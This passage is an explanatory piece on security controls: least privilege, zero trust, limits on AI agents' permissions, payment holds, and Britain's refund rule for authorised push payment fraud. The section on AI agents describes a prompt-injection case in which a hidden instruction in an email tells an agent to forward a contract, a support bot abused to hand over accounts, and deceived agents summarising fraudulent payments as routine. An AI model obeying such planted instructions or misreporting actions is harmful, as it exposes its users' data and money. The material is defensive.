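The first control, least privilege, means giving each account only the access its owner's job requires. It takes constant upkeep because people change jobs and tend to keep their old permissions. Restricting programs is easy on a clerk's computer but much harder on a developer's, as the Binance theft showed. Monitoring, like any other form of detection, produces false alarms.

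A fast response matters more than it used to. Some intruders using the AI agent ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning may be too late. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to shut off a suspicious account, even at the risk of locking out an employee who is working late.

Backups need testing, because an organisation may otherwise discover during an attack that a copy is incomplete or takes weeks to restore. At least one copy should be out of reach of the administrators' everyday accounts. Backups cannot undo the theft of data, such as the members' details taken from the Co-op.

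Even in the second organisation, the attacker can read the clerk's email and write to suppliers in her name. Some employees also need access to things worth stealing. A personnel officer has to open the staff database, so an attacker with that officer's login and computer can open it too.

### Zero trust

Traditional network security concentrates on the boundary and largely trusts whoever is inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guide to the alternative (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request for access, with the least privilege necessary, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised." A request from head office gets no extra trust for its location.

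NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" compares the traditional network design to an airport, where passengers go through security once and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protection.

When an employee asks to open the personnel database, for example, a gateway in front of it sends the request to a program called a policy engine. The engine checks who is asking, whether that person's job requires the database, and whether the computer is known and has up-to-date software. It can also take into account the time, the location and how the employee normally behaves. If the engine approves the request, the gateway opens a connection for that session. The approval doesn't apply to the payroll system, which makes its own check.

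One way to build this is micro-segmentation, which splits the single trusted network into many small isolated ones, each holding one system or a small group of related systems behind its own gateway. Unlike an air gap, the gateways let approved requests through, so people can still work remotely and use cloud services. A stricter alternative is to let staff use a system only from a directly connected terminal, but Rose and colleagues judge this disproportionate in most cases.

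They also write that zero trust prevents a compromised account from moving through the network, but an attacker can still go wherever the account has permission to go. A gateway could have stopped the thieves at Binance from using the stolen deployment token only if it had detected that the use was abnormal.

The change is also slow. An organisation first needs a list of its users, devices and systems, and of who needs access to what. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of old and new designs indefinitely. The list also needs protection, because an intruder can use it to see which accounts are worth stealing.

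### What an AI agent may do

The same reasoning applies to software that acts for people. In 2020 Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker had no right to do, and that agents may log in with weaker credentials than people use. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a KrebsOnSecurity report from June 2026 that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. A support bot that can hand over accounts is as dangerous as a careless help desk, and it can handle far more requests.

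Least privilege could be stricter for agents than for people. Employers usually set a person's permissions by role, because nobody has time to change them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this compromise is unnecessary for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out which permissions the task needs and grant only those.

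Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the week's emails from suppliers, and the agent gets permission only to read that mailbox. If one email contains a hidden instruction to forward a contract, the agent may try to obey, but it cannot send anything. This restriction is much more reliable than a system prompt telling the agent to be careful, because it works even when the agent is deceived.

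This protection depends on the program granting the right permissions and on outsiders being unable to alter the task. Some tasks also require a risky combination of permissions. For example, an agent that answers suppliers has to both read messages from strangers and send messages out, so an attacker could ask it for confidential information and receive it in the reply. The employer can reduce the harm by denying that agent access to confidential files.

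*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences that are hard to reverse. An agent can safely draft an email or suggest a meeting time, since someone can correct either one later. It should get a person's approval before paying an invoice, deleting records or sending a file outside the company.

The person who approves an agent's actions has to read what they are approving. An employee who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so the agent should request approval rarely. The approval screen should also take the recipient and amount directly from the payment system, because a deceived agent's own summary will describe a fraudulent payment as a routine one.

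Governments have been more cautious still. On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on AI agents. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), they recommended using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. That would rule out many of the jobs companies most want agents to do, including much work in finance and customer support.

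### Slowing a payment down and getting it back

When the victim sends money willingly, dividing the network doesn't help. The remaining protections are in the payment itself.

Delaying a payment gives people time to discover the deception, but somebody has to use that time. In the two FBI cases where the real contractor exposed the fraud by asking about a missing payment, a one-day hold without any verification would probably have achieved nothing. A hold works better if the bank or the finance department uses it to call the supposed recipient. A hold may also help a private customer whom a fraudster has rushed, though a victim of romance-baiting may wait and then confirm the payment.

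A company can limit its loss by restricting the first payment to a new account to a small sum and releasing the rest once the supplier has confirmed, on a known phone number, that the money arrived. The thieves at Binance emptied five wallets in four minutes, so even an hour's hold on very large transfers might have let staff intervene. But the thieves were sending commands to the service that authorises transfers, so the hold could have worked only if that service couldn't override it.

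After a payment has been sent, the sender's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left, so victims should call their bank before they try to work out what happened. Blocked transfers and recoveries saved most of the money that the Appalachian State group's victims tried to send.

### Britain's refund rule

Banks have traditionally left customers to bear the remaining loss from a payment they made, even if a fraudster talked them into it. Britain calls such scams authorised push payment fraud, and since 7 October 2024 it has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims. In June 2026, Seers reported in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* that no other country had such a requirement.

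The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that make domestic bank transfers. Firms must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100. They can refuse customers who took too little care, for instance by ignoring warnings. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund, which gives the receiving firm a financial reason to look for mule accounts. A university defrauded like Appalachian State would still bear its own loss.

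Three sets of figures describe the results. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), counts claims under the rule. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned from Frontier Economics, counts frauds by the date of the payment. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the latest totals from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. UK Finance counts cases by the date the bank closed them and includes international payments and larger companies.

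| Figures | Period | Losses | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | October 2024 to March 2026 | No comparison with earlier years | 88% (£316 million) |
| Independent evaluation | First year of the rule, compared with 2023 | Down about 21%, or £73 million a year | 65%, up from 54% |
| UK Finance | First half of 2026, compared with first half of 2025 | Up 22%, to £316 million | 65% |

The two £316 million figures match by coincidence. The first is money refunded over 18 months, and the second is money lost in six months.

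Victims clearly get more of their money back, but the rule's effect on the amount of fraud is less certain. Every firm came under the rule at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut their fraud rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. That fits the rule's incentive, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve somewhat without a new rule.

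Frontier Economics attributes the rise in UK Finance's 2025 figures largely to investment frauds that happened before the rule and came to light much later. This explanation becomes less plausible as time passes. It is also unlikely to explain the 25% rise in cases in the first half of 2026, because 69% of those cases were purchase scams, which people usually notice sooner. Fraud may have fallen in the rule's first year and then begun to grow again.

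Some of the fraud may also have moved to other kinds of payment. Between 2023 and 2025, personal customers' losses through international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million to £60 million. Losses through payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since well before the rule took effect.

The main objection to the rule is that customers who expect a refund will be less careful. The regulator sees no sign of this, since firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but that figure is a poor measure of caution. Firms told Frontier Economics that they found the standard hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that the effect has been large so far. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, though more will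 hear of it as claims accumulate.

UK Finance, which represents the banks, traces 58% of cases to online platforms and 16% to telecommunications networks, and it wants those companies to contribute to the cost of preventing fraud. The banks have an obvious interest in sharing that cost, but the argument for making receiving banks pay half also applies to a platform that carries a fraudster's advertisement, because a company that loses nothing from a fraud has less reason to stop it.
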